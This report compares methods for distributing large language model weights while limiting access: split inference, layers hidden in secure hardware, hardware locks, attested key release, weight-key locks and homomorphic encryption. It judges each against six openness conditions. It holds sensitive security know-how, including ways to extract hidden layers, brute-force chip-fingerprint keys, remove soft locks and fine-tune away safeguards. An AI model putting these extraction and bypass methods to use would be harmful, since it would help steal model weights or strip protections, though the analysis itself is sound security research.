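risk(copy) ≤ (1 + ε) × risk(original).

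A split is safe if having the device's part does not help anyone make a better copy of the model. More exactly, if an attacker who has the device's part and can query the complete model can build an ε₁-approximation in a feasible amount of time, then an attacker who can only send queries can build one that is about as good. The exchange between the device and the server is efficient if the server does only a small fraction of the work of running the whole model, for example a tenth. It is secure if the device's owner learns nothing from it beyond the input, the output and the part of the model already on the device.

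Jain and colleagues prove that SLIP's exchange is secure against an owner who follows the rules but records everything, without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve. They also add random checks to catch owners who return false results. With L layers, k checks per layer and arithmetic that uses p different numbers, the chance that the server accepts a wrong answer is at most L ÷ pᵏ. For 80 layers, two checks per layer and p of about 2 billion, that is around 2 in 10¹⁷.

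The proofs show that the exchange does not leak the withheld weights, but they assume that the split was safe to begin with. Refael and colleagues only hypothesize that every large language model has a safe split. The proofs also cover only simple layered networks without attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate different parts of a text to one another, although Jain and colleagues expect the method to work with attention too. Neither paper's method stops an attacker from copying a model through ordinary queries, as people can already try to do with closed models.

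SLIP could also be slow because each split layer needs its own exchange with the server. Splitting a third of the layers in the invented 80-layer model would mean about 27 round trips, or 1.35 seconds per token at 50 milliseconds each. Refael and colleagues estimated only 71 milliseconds for data transfer and 150 for the device, but they simulated a simplified model rather than building the system. The server also has to calculate Dr in advance for each new set of random numbers, which they say takes a lot of computation. If this preparation counts, the server's share of the operations is probably higher than their figure of 1.5%.

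By definition, a safe split makes the download no more useful than an API account to anyone who wants to copy the model. A developer who fully protects the withheld weights has therefore released something close to a closed model, even if 95% of the weights are on the user's disk.

### A small protected part on the customer's premises

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, cannot send data to an outside server. In *Position: On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues suggest installing the whole model on the customer's own machines, with a few layers inside secure hardware that the customer cannot read. They presented the idea at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and published a revised version as *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. This arrangement avoids sending data over the internet, but the developer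 must still choose which layers to hide.

To compare the options, Huang and colleagues tried to build a working copy of the hidden layers from 51,000 examples, as a customer might. They then divided the copy's score by the original's, averaged over six kinds of task, so 100% would mean that the copy performed as well as the original.

| Model | Only the last layer hidden | One or two early layers hidden | Every layer hidden |
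|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding the last layer gave little protection. On two of the tests, the copy of Llama2-7B did slightly better than the original. Hiding one or two early layers worked about as well as hiding everything, although those layers made up only 2.5% of Llama2-70B and about 6% of Phi-2. When early layers were hidden, the copies scored at or near zero in mathematics and programming. Most of their remaining points came from tests such as multiple-choice exams, where guessing earns some marks.

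The position of the hidden layers therefore mattered more than their number. In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth kept the copy near 20%, while hiding a later layer protected the model less. Hiding only a small part of the first layer left 85% recoverable. In Phi-2 only the very first layers gave good protection, and in OPT-350M, a much smaller model, the middle layers were best. A developer would have to test each model to learn which layers to withhold.

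Refael and colleagues also found that early layers matter most, which makes the result more convincing. This finding suggests that withholding the last four layers, as in the 80-layer example, protects a model poorly. Withholding layers 1 to 4 would probably be safer for the developer, but the device would then have to send the user's actual text to the server.

### How far the evidence on extraction goes

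Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic about withholding only a small part of the model. They say that attackers can easily reconstruct such parts in small models, and that nobody yet understands well how the effort required depends on the model's size, its design, the share withheld and the method of attack. They also found that early work on language models had not measured how much it matters where the model is split. Huang and colleagues' experiments partly fill that gap.

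Those experiments used a fairly weak attacker, though. Nobody could rebuild a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch with 51,000 examples, so matching the protection of a fully hidden model is an easy standard to meet. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with up to 500,000 examples. The copy with an early layer missing improved only from 25.3% to 25.8%, while the copy with the last layer missing went from 86.5% to 96.9%. This is good evidence that hiding an early layer protects against a moderately determined customer, but a rival company could spend far more on an attack.

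Two other tests favour the defender. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) conceals weights inside the layers of Llama-3-8B, and an attempt to rebuild them produced a model with a perplexity of about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) spreads a model over many participants and keeps changing the weights so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. An attacker with a complete set of mismatched pieces still had to do a large share of the training a new model would need. The same paper warns, however, that someone who keeps the genuine weights they have and trains only the rest may end up with an equally capable model.

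*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) supports that warning with experiments in which researchers attacked devices running small image-recognition models. They spent more than $5,000 on computation without recovering all 21 layers of ResNet-18. But the early layers they did recover made it cheaper to train an equivalent model, and the copy resembled the original more closely when they had more of the layers. Users of a split release get most of the layers without an attack.

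It is unclear how these results apply to the largest models. The biggest model in these extraction tests is Llama2-70B, and 5% of Kimi K3 would be 140 billion parameters, twice the size of that model. Training a substitute that large would be expensive even if the method worked perfectly. On the other hand, the people who designed the protections ran most of the tests that favour them. Casper and colleagues report that tamper-resistant training looked much stronger in its developers' tests than when other teams attacked it, and the same could happen here.

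### Split releases and the six conditions

The table shows whether the 80-layer model meets each of the six conditions, assuming that anyone can download the first 76 layers and that the developer's server is running.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obtainable by anyone | No | Nobody outside the company can get the last four layers |
| Complete | No | The download lacks 5% of the weights |
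| Readable | In part | Users can read the weights they have |
| Independently runnable | No | Every token needs the server |
| Modifiable | In part | Users can change the 76 layers but need the server to use the result |
| Redistributable | In part | Users can pass on the 76 layers, but a copy works only if the server accepts the new user |

Modification is the hardest of these to judge. Users can change any number in the 76 layers, but they need to know which changes would improve the model. Fine-tuning determines this by comparing the model's output with the desired output and passing corrections, called gradients, back through the layers from last to first. When the developer has the last layers, the gradients have to start on its server. Training a model across such a cut is called split learning. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) describes the device sending one activation for each token and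 receiving one gradient in return. Training the invented model on a million tokens of text would transfer about 16 gigabytes in each direction per pass through the text.

The developer can withhold the gradients or send false ones. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks in which a server uses false gradients to steer the user's layers towards behaviour that exposes private data. A user who fine-tunes this way has to trust the developer throughout training.

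If the developer withheld the first four layers instead, users would need less help from the server. It would convert each training text into activations once, and users could store these and train the other 76 layers on their own hardware. This might work nearly as well as fine-tuning the complete model. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models with a few withheld layers came within 4% of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning became less effective when more layers were withheld, and Llama2-7B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 29% with one withheld layer to 21% with five.

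Fine-tuning the downloaded layers counts as modifying the model, since it changes most of the weights and can change how the model behaves. Users could also remove safeguards this way, and the developer could not see the tampering directly because the altered layers are on the user's machine. But fine-tuning does not fully meet the condition, because the user still cannot run the fine-tuned model without the server. GPLv3's drafters objected to a similar dependence on device manufacturers.

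Redistribution has the same weakness. A user can give the 76 layers to a friend, but the developer decides whether its server answers the friend's requests. If the server accepts requests from everyone, the friend's copy is as useful as the original until the developer changes that policy.

This dependence would end if someone trained and published a good substitute for the missing layers. Anyone could then combine it with the 76 downloaded layers and run the result at home. The combined model could meet all six conditions, but it would be an open-weight release by whoever trained the substitute, not by the developer, and it might perform worse than the original.

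## Hardware locking: the model runs only on approved machines

Unlike a split model, a hardware-locked model can be stored in full on the user's disk, but it works properly only on machines the developer has chosen. Developers can either alter the weights so that the model performs badly on other machines, or encrypt the weights and send the decryption key only to a machine that has proved what it is running.

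Casper and colleagues treat hardware locking as a single technique. They describe a chain of trust from secure hardware to the model, which fits the encrypted version, and they see the need for highly specialised hardware as a significant barrier. But the paper they cite, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024), describes locks that alter the weights and mostly rely on ordinary graphics chips. The two versions should be judged separately because they let users do very different things.

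### Weights that resist compression

Clifford and colleagues want to make a leaked model inconvenient to use on the wrong hardware. One of their examples is a diagnostic model that works only with a particular MRI scanner. They distinguish soft locks from hard locks. Write P for how well a model performs, T for how long it takes to run, m for the original model, L for the locked version and u for any unapproved machine. A soft lock satisfies

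P(L, u) ≪ P(m, u) or T(L, u) ≫ T(m, u),

so the model still runs elsewhere, but much less accurately or much more slowly. Under a hard lock, the model does no better on u than random guessing. On approved machines, both kinds should leave accuracy and speed about the same as before.

One of the soft locks exploits quantization, the practice of storing weights at lower precision, for example 8 bits each instead of 32, to save memory and time. Chips support different number formats. Of the ten AI chips Clifford and colleagues compared, only two supported 4-bit whole numbers. A developer can therefore favour some chips by training a model to work in one format and fail in another.

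The training minimises the sum of two terms:

E(approved format) + λ(ε − E(other format))².

E is the model's error, ε is the error the developer wants in the other format, and λ sets the weight of that second aim. Clifford and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 5. On the usual measure, a model that gave ten possible answers equal probability would have an error of about 2.3, so a target of 5 trains the model to give wrong answers high probability.

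They tried this on two small image-recognition models, ResNet18 and ResNet50. The table gives each model's accuracy in the approved format, then in the other one.

| Approved format → other format | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit → 8-bit floating point | 90% → 25% | 92% → 25% |
| 16-bit floating point → 8-bit whole numbers | 90% → 28% | 91% → 30% |
| A variant 16-bit format → 8-bit whole numbers | 90% → 18% | 91% → 10% |
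| 8-bit whole numbers → 8-bit floating point | 47% → 41% | 50% → 43% |

Without the lock, both models scored about 88% whichever format they used, so the lock caused the losses. The lock failed when the two formats had the same precision: it ruined the model in the approved format and made little further difference in the other. The method can stop people from compressing a model, but it could not distinguish between two kinds of 8-bit chip. Clifford and colleagues simulated the formats in software, so the accuracy figures do not come from running the models on different chips.

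Users without a suitable chip can avoid the lower accuracy by using software to imitate the approved format, but the model runs more slowly. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown with OPT-2.7B, a small language model, on a single Nvidia chip. It processed 3,505 tokens of prompt per second when the chip handled the format itself and 1,865, roughly half as many, when software imitated it. A single multiplication of two large matrices took 3.5 times as long with imitation.

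A lock against compression can also cost users memory. If Kimi K3 worked only at 16 bits per parameter, it would take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 2 = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes,

or 5.6 terabytes, compared with 1.56 for the actual download. Holding it would take about 30 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That would put K3 out of reach of many more people, but anyone with enough equipment could still run it.

Users can sometimes remove a soft lock. Clifford and colleagues tested this on a related lock against pruning, which deletes the least important weights so that some chips can skip them. When the lock targeted models with half their weights deleted, retraining for about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. When it targeted the deletion of 5% or 25%, retraining did not fully restore the model. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation, recovered a lot of accuracy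 in some cases and hardly any in others. Retraining requires suitable data, which a user may not have, but the group acknowledges that none of its locks provides security on its own.

### Weights scrambled with a chip's fingerprint

Clifford and colleagues use a measurable trait of the hardware as the key for a hard lock. One such trait is how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip) a graphics chip needs to add numbers repeatedly. Nvidia's A100 took 307,289 cycles, while the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 both took 309,338.

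The developer measures this number on an approved chip and uses it to scramble the weights, either by encrypting them or by shuffling their order. Users receive only the scrambled file. When they load the model, a program measures their chip and uses the result to unscramble the weights. If the number is wrong, they come out as nonsense.

The method worked as intended on a ResNet18 model that sorted pictures into ten categories. Accuracy was 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10%, the same as guessing, with a wrong one. Unscrambling took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the scrambling method. The weights are unscrambled only when the model loads, so inference is no slower. The time should grow in proportion to the number of weights, so at the fastest of these rates K3 would need up to a day of processor time. However, many processors could share the work, and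 the group had not tried to make its code fast.

The clock fingerprint is a weak key. It has five hexadecimal digits, so there are at most

16⁵ = 1,048,576

possible values. Trying all of them on the small test model at 0.3 seconds each would take about 3.6 days on one processor, or less than an hour on 100. Clifford and colleagues found a way to slow this down. Real weights mostly cluster around zero, whereas weights decrypted with the wrong key are spread evenly, so an attacker can reject a wrong guess with a quick statistical check. Two of their scrambling methods make wrong guesses look like real weights, which forces the attacker to run the model each time. That raises the total to between 16 and 33 days of processor time for the test model, and the increase should be larger for bigger models.

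An attacker with access to an approved chip does not need to guess the fingerprint. All chips of the same family can share one, and the paper includes a list of fingerprints and the program that measures them. A person could rent an approved chip for a few minutes and measure its fingerprint. Clifford and colleagues' results do not cover this case, because they assume the attacker has the locked file but not the approved hardware. The clock lock also does not protect the weights once they are unlocked in the computer's memory, where the machine's owner could save an unlocked copy.

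A software update might also lock honest users out of a model, because an H100 gave different clock fingerprints under two versions of Nvidia's software. Clifford and colleagues suggest building in some tolerance for such changes.

Other fingerprints can identify a single device. Each chip's memory starts up in a slightly different state, and this pattern can supply more than 256 bits, too many to guess. A developer could use it to lock a model to one machine instead of a whole family of chips, which makes a large difference to whether the release is open. Clifford and colleagues estimate an error rate of 5% for this method, compared with less than 0.1% for the clock.

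### A decryption key released after attestation

The encrypted kind of hardware locking relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the operating system cannot read. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed proof of which software is running inside. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains how to run a model this way. Its listed uses include installing a model on a customer's premises "without sharing the model with the customer".

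In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, was promoting an open standard for such arrangements, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique summed up its purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer", according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The exchange has much the same core as the one in the design guide:

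1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a set of conditions for decrypting them. The customer gets the encrypted file, while the decryption key stays with a separate service called a key broker.
2. The customer starts the approved program in an enclave. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
3. The hardware measures the program by computing a short code from it, which changes if anyone alters the software. It signs this measurement together with the challenge and a temporary public key, which others can use to encrypt messages to the enclave.
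4. The broker checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement meets the developer's conditions. If any check fails, it does not send the key.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

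The challenge stops a customer from reusing an old proof after changing the software. The temporary public key stops anyone who intercepts the broker's reply from using it.

The program in the enclave does not have to be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both parties to be able to audit its source code, so that the customer can check what happens to its data and the developer can check that the weights do not leak. Customers may be able to read the program and write a modified version, but that version has a different measurement and gets no key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Siddique, September 2026) makes this part of the design, so that one changed measurement leads to a different decision. GPLv3's drafters objected to a similar restriction on modified software in locked devices.

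OPAQUE says it carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software also produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is reasonable evidence that the exchange can work on real chips from several makers, though it comes from the company promoting the standard.

The tests OPAQUE has published for others to run show much less. All 91 pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the graphics chip. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with a placeholder in place of the key. Help Net Security points out that passing these tests confirms the code's logic, and that a developer would need a separate test on the machine it plans to use. None of the tests shows whether a determined customer could get the weights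 out of a real enclave. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind, and a signature can be valid even if an attacker has stolen the signing key from the hardware.

The standard also lets developers withdraw access if the conditions change. The simplest way is for the broker to refuse the next request. An enclave that already has the key could presumably continue until it restarts, unless the approved program has to renew its permission regularly. The developer can require regular renewal because it chooses which program to approve.

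How much control the developer keeps depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

- **The developer's account with a cloud company.** This is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the account could change the rules and decrypt the weights.
- **The developer's own machine.** This avoids relying on the cloud company's key service, but the developer has to build a secure service and protect its connection to the enclave.
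- **Inside the enclave.** The key never leaves the protected area, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service might have to stay switched on to remember the key.

For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging each use of the key. The developer would then know when a machine decrypts the model, but not what people ask it.

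Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has the necessary features, so the hardware is less exotic than Casper and colleagues' description suggests. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how companies can run other developers' secret models on their own machines, with a broker that releases keys after attestation. Corvex (2026) announced a commercial product of this type for two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia notes that its design does not cover flaws in the application, attacks that stop the service, or the security of networks and storage outside the enclave.

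According to NVIDIA, companies that must keep their data on site often have to build their own models or use open-source ones. An attested key would let a developer compete for those customers while keeping its model closed.

### A secret key made of weights

Developers can also lock a model by removing a small set of its most important weights, which then serve as the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called AdaLoc that uses about 5% of the model as the key. It picks the neurons (the network's small connected units) whose weights are largest in total and sets those weights to zero. Anyone who has the missing values can put them back and restore the model's full performance.

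Removing so little does so much damage because the effect builds up from layer to layer. In a simplified network with L layers, Wang and colleagues calculate that removing a fraction α of the weights, starting with the largest, multiplies the main term in their limit on the output's variation by at most (1 − α)ᴸ. For 5% and 80 layers, that is

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2% of its former size. The output becomes almost the same whatever the input is. This calculation assumes randomly distributed weights in a plain network, so it explains the effect better than it predicts the exact loss in a real model.

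The experiments showed a similarly large drop in accuracy. An image-recognition model, ResNet-152, scored 88.88% with the key and 1.02% without it on a test with 100 categories, where guessing would score 1%. A version of the language model BERT scored 87.2% with the key and 25.3% without it when sorting news stories into four groups.

AdaLoc is meant mainly for models that developers update often. With three earlier methods, fine-tuning the locked model adapted the remaining weights to work without the key, and people who lacked it could then score between 76% and 87% on the same 100-category test. AdaLoc updates only the weights in the key, so the other 95% do not adapt to working without it. The developer also has less to send out. For a model the size of K3, the key would be about 78 gigabytes, compared with 1.56 terabytes for the full model.

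Wang and colleagues then tried to break their own lock by fine-tuning the public weights with up to 20% of the relevant data. They recovered at most 6.1% accuracy on a test with 100 categories and 28.3% on one with ten. These results are encouraging for developers, but the models were small and the attacker had limited data, much as in Huang and colleagues' tests of hidden layers.

The missing weights work on any machine that can run the rest of the model, so this lock isn't tied to a particular type of chip. The outcome depends on how the developer delivers those weights. If approved users receive them as an ordinary file, they have the full model and can run it without further help, as in a gated download. If the weights stay inside an enclave, the user has 95% of a model and depends on protected hardware for the rest. Wang and colleagues expect developers to combine their method with enclaves,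 so that a leaked copy of the public part is useless.

### Hardware locks and the six conditions

The table applies to a locked file that anyone can download, under a licence that lets people modify and share it. The middle column covers a lock based on the clock fingerprint of a graphics chip that anyone can buy or rent.

| Condition | Weights that resist compression | Weights scrambled with a fingerprint | Key released after attestation |
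|---|---|---|---|
| Obtainable by anyone | Yes | Yes, with an approved chip | No, only the encrypted file |
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes, but encrypted |
| Readable | Yes | Yes, once unlocked | No |
| Independently runnable | Yes, with some loss of speed or more memory | Yes, on an approved chip | No, starting the model takes a key from the broker |
| Modifiable | Yes | Yes, once unlocked | No, unless the developer approves software for it |
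| Redistributable | Yes | Yes, and an unlocked copy works on other chips | In part, because a copy works only if the broker approves the new machine |

A model that only resists compression is an open-weight release. The developer may have kept a more convenient version, but users have every weight of the published version and can run it on any sufficiently powerful machine. Casper and colleagues say that users of hardware-locked models cannot independently run the full model. This is wrong for this kind of lock, even though the lock comes from the paper they cite.

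With a fingerprint lock, the answer depends on whether the approved chip is on general sale. If it is, a user can buy one, unlock the model and run it without contacting the developer. The model would keep working if the developer closed down, as long as the user kept a compatible version of the software. Needing the approved chip is similar to needing powerful machines for K3, except that K3 needs them because of its size, while the lock blocks machines that could otherwise run the model.

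A model locked to a popular chip is close enough to an open-weight release to deserve the name. In NVIDIA's copy of the July 2026 letter, an open-weight model is one that anyone can run "on their own infrastructure", and a company with the wrong brand of chip could not run the locked model. But it takes only one person with an approved chip to save the unlocked weights and share them, which the licence in this example allows. A model locked to a single machine, or to a chip that only the developer's chosen customers can get, is not close enough to deserve the name.

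Selling the hardware to the public makes no such difference when the key depends on attestation. Anyone who buys an H100 can ask for the key, but the broker sends it only if the request meets the developer's conditions. Even if the broker approved every genuine H100, users would lose the model the first time their machines restarted after the broker shut down. In daily use they might hardly notice that they need the developer's cooperation to start the model, because all of it runs on their premises and their prompts never have to leave the building.

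If the developer can revoke the key, it can take the model away from people who are already running it. If the developer instead stored the key permanently in the approved machine and gave up any power to cancel it, the user could run the full model with no further action by the developer. The release would then meet the condition that Casper and colleagues emphasise. But the user still could not read the weights, fine-tune them freely or move them to another machine, so the release would fall short of the letter's definition. *Reclaiming “Open AI”* (2024) associates open-weight distribution with full control by the user. It proposes "open access" for models that people can run locally but only with authorisation, which is a better name for such cases.

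## Homomorphic encryption: the user computes on weights that stay encrypted

When a developer locks a model with an attested key, the enclave has to decrypt the weights before running the model. Homomorphic encryption avoids this step by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, so a user could run a model on an ordinary machine that never holds the unencrypted weights. In a footnote to their June 2025 design guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, which is why their design uses an enclave.

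### A small example

Write E(m) for the encryption of a number m. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, define a homomorphic scheme by two properties:

decrypt(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b + ε

decrypt(E(a) ⊙ E(b)) = a × b + ε.

Here ⊕ and ⊙ are operations anyone can perform on the encrypted numbers, and ε is a small error that some schemes avoid.

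The Paillier scheme can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply them together. Multiplying two ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies the number inside by k. These two operations are enough for the basic step of a neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights 3 and 5 in encrypted form. It chooses two secret prime numbers, here 5 and 7, and publishes their product, 35. To encrypt m, it picks a random number r and computes

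E(m) = (1 + 35m) × r³⁵ mod 1,225,

where 1,225 is 35² and "mod" means the remainder after division. With r = 2 for the first weight and r = 3 for the second, the published ciphertexts are E(3) = 683 and E(5) = 257. A user with the inputs 2 and 4 then computes

683² × 257⁴ mod 1,225 = 914.

The result, 914, is an encryption of 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26, but the user has seen only 683, 257 and 914. The developer can decrypt it because it knows the primes, 5 and 7. It finds the smallest number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, which is 12, and computes 914¹² mod 1,225 = 1,121. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 32. The developer then multiplies by 3 to undo the 12, since 3 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. This gives 96, and 96 mod 35 = 26.

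Anyone can work out that 35 is 5 × 7, so a real key uses a product of more than 600 digits. Without the random number r, a user could encrypt every possible weight and look for matches in the published file. This would be easy for a model like Kimi K3, whose 4-bit weights have only 16 possible values.

### From one sum to a whole network

Paillier encryption cannot handle the second layer of a network because it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. The weights of that layer are encrypted, and so are its inputs, which are the results of the first layer. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers. The language-model systems described below use one called CKKS, which works with approximate numbers and packs thousands of them into each ciphertext.

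Networks also need nonlinear steps, without which a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. One example is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials and division. CKKS can do neither directly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, explain that developers have to replace such functions with approximations built from additions and multiplications, usually polynomials. They give a bound on the degree d (the highest power in the polynomial) that is enough to keep the error below τ:

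d ≥ h × (C ÷ τ)^(1/s).

Here h is half the width of the range of inputs, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range doubles this bound, so a few extreme values, which language models regularly produce, increase the computation needed for every input. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced the range in Llama-2-7B from about 2,400 to 6 without retraining, by putting fixed tokens before the prompt and rotating the model's internal values to spread out the large ones.

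Deep networks are also difficult to run because they need many multiplications in a row. Each ciphertext contains a little random noise, which the scheme's security depends on, and multiplication makes the noise grow. CKKS controls it by discarding part of the ciphertext after each multiplication, so a fresh ciphertext allows only a limited number of successive multiplications, known as levels. A polynomial of degree 63 uses up log₂(64) = 6 levels.

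When the levels run out, the computer has to refresh the ciphertext through bootstrapping, a slow procedure that restores levels without revealing the number inside. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), the AR-HE system originally needed 11,751 refreshes to generate one token with GPT-2 small. Better planning cut this to 1,072, and the time per token fell from 4,715 seconds to 544.

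### Who holds the keys

What homomorphic encryption does for a user depends on whose secrets it protects. Three arrangements are relevant here.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can decrypt | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | The developer's server | The user | Run the whole model |
| Encrypted weights, with the developer encrypting inputs | The user | The developer | Encrypt every input and decrypt every result |
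| Encrypted weights, with the developer only decrypting outputs | The user | The developer | Decrypt every result |

Most research is about hiding the user's prompt. In Fan and colleagues' system, the user's device converts the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and sends them to a server, along with evaluation keys that let the server multiply and refresh ciphertexts but not read them. The server runs the model with unencrypted weights and returns an encrypted result. Fan and colleagues state that this protects the user's text but not the weights. If the weights are secret, the user has no part of the model, and the service is a closed API with better privacy.

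Casper and colleagues describe a different use, in which the developer would publish an encrypted model but keep the exclusive ability to encrypt inputs for it. Users would request that encryption through an API. They do not say who would decrypt the answers, but it would have to be the developer or someone it trusts, because in an ordinary homomorphic scheme the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights.

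Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, a proposal for distributing models while keeping control over their use, spell out the whole exchange:

1. The user sends an input to the developer's platform, which encrypts it and sends it back.
2. The user runs the encrypted model on the encrypted input.
3. The user sends the encrypted result to the platform, which decrypts it.

The user therefore contacts the platform twice for each run. The platform also sees the unencrypted input, unless it encrypts the input inside an enclave. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers would gain little from running the model locally.

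Encrypting the inputs may also give the developer less control than it seems to. In the Paillier example, the user used 2 and 4 unencrypted, because plain inputs worked with encrypted weights. CKKS can also combine plain and encrypted numbers, so a user could skip the developer's encryption step unless the scheme were designed to prevent this. The user would still need the developer to decrypt the answer.

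Cheng and colleagues' other version relies on homomorphic encryption. Anyone can encrypt inputs with a key the developer publishes, but the developer decrypts results only for inputs it has approved. The user could in principle keep the input private, though the developer would still see every answer.

Decrypting results for users is risky for the developer. In the Paillier example, a user could submit 683 as a supposed result and learn that the first weight is 3. Entering the inputs 1 and 0 would also reveal that weight. The leak could be much larger with CKKS. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted text generation, uses ciphertexts with room for 32,768 numbers, so one careless decryption could expose that many weights. The developer would need proof that each ciphertext came from running the whole model on a permitted input. Cheng and colleagues list such a proof as optional, but the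 scheme does not look safe without one.

A related technique, functional encryption, would let users read a model's answers but not its weights. Cheng and colleagues consider it too limited for large models because it supports only a small set of functions. In their version, the user would still have to ask the platform to encrypt each input.

A user's query can be hidden without hiding the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a method for people who want to use a public model but lack the hardware. The user sends the work to two servers, and neither learns anything about the query unless they cooperate with each other. To check that the servers' answer is correct, the user needs extra information that the model's owner posts with the weights. A phone could use Llama 2-70B this way with 179 megabytes of storage,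 compared with 140 gigabytes to run the model locally.

The release in that case is an ordinary open-weight release. Users rely on the two servers for convenience, but they can choose other servers or buy the hardware, and the owner has no role after posting the files. A release therefore becomes less open when cryptography hides the weights from the people meant to receive them, not whenever cryptography is used.

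### Why each token can require the developer

With encrypted weights, each run of the model on the user's computer produces an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary (128,256 scores for Llama-3-8B). The user cannot see which score is highest. The simplest solution is to send the scores to the developer, which decrypts them, picks a token and returns it. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then take 1,000 requests, as in split inference. If the developer also encrypts the inputs, it can include the encrypted token in the same reply.

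The alternative is to choose the token under encryption. This is difficult because finding the largest of many numbers normally takes comparisons, and CKKS can only approximate each comparison, using a long polynomial. A knockout tournament among 128,256 scores would need 17 rounds of these approximate comparisons.

Avitan and colleagues' method, CutMax, finds the highest score without comparing scores. In each round, it subtracts the average from every score, divides by a multiple of the scores' spread, adds 1 and raises the result to an odd power such as 11. The highest score grows relative to the others, and after three or four rounds it is almost the only one left. CutMax was 24 to 35 times faster than earlier methods. The team also adapted it to sampling, in which the model picks at random among likely tokens, by first adding suitable random numbers to the scores.

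After choosing a token, the computer also has to look up that token's numerical representation and feed it back into the model without seeing which token it is. AR-HE does this, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* describes it as the first CKKS system on a GPU server to do so. The user can stay offline between sending the prompt and receiving the answer. The same approach with encrypted weights would let the developer decrypt once per answer instead of once per token.

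AR-HE needed 4,630 seconds to process the prompt with GPT-2 small on Nvidia H100 chips and 544 seconds for each generated token, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 16 hours. The computer also cannot detect when the model has finished its answer, so it would have to generate a fixed number of tokens or check with the developer when to stop.

### How large a model can run under encryption

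For hidden prompts, results from 2026 have overtaken Casper and colleagues' limit of tens of millions of parameters by a factor of several hundred.

| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens | 85 seconds for the prompt, then 33 per token |
| Park and colleagues, slides | Llama, 7 or 8 billion parameters | 8 RTX 5090 | 128 tokens | 15 seconds to the first token, then 1 per token |
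| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 366 seconds for the prompt |

The newest result is from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a program that automatically divides the encrypted calculation among several graphics chips. It processed a prompt with 128 private tokens on Llama-3-8B in 85.3 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 21.6 seconds on eight. Eight chips were only about four times as fast as one because some parts of the calculation have to wait for others. Neither this paper nor the one by Fan and colleagues gives a time per generated token.

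At one token per second, Park and colleagues' system is slow but usable for short answers. It uses about 300 times as much card time per token as Cunningham's single card did with the unencrypted Mistral 7B, although the cards and models differ. The group considers encrypting everything impractical, and its January system processes up to 3,968 tokens of the prompt without encryption.

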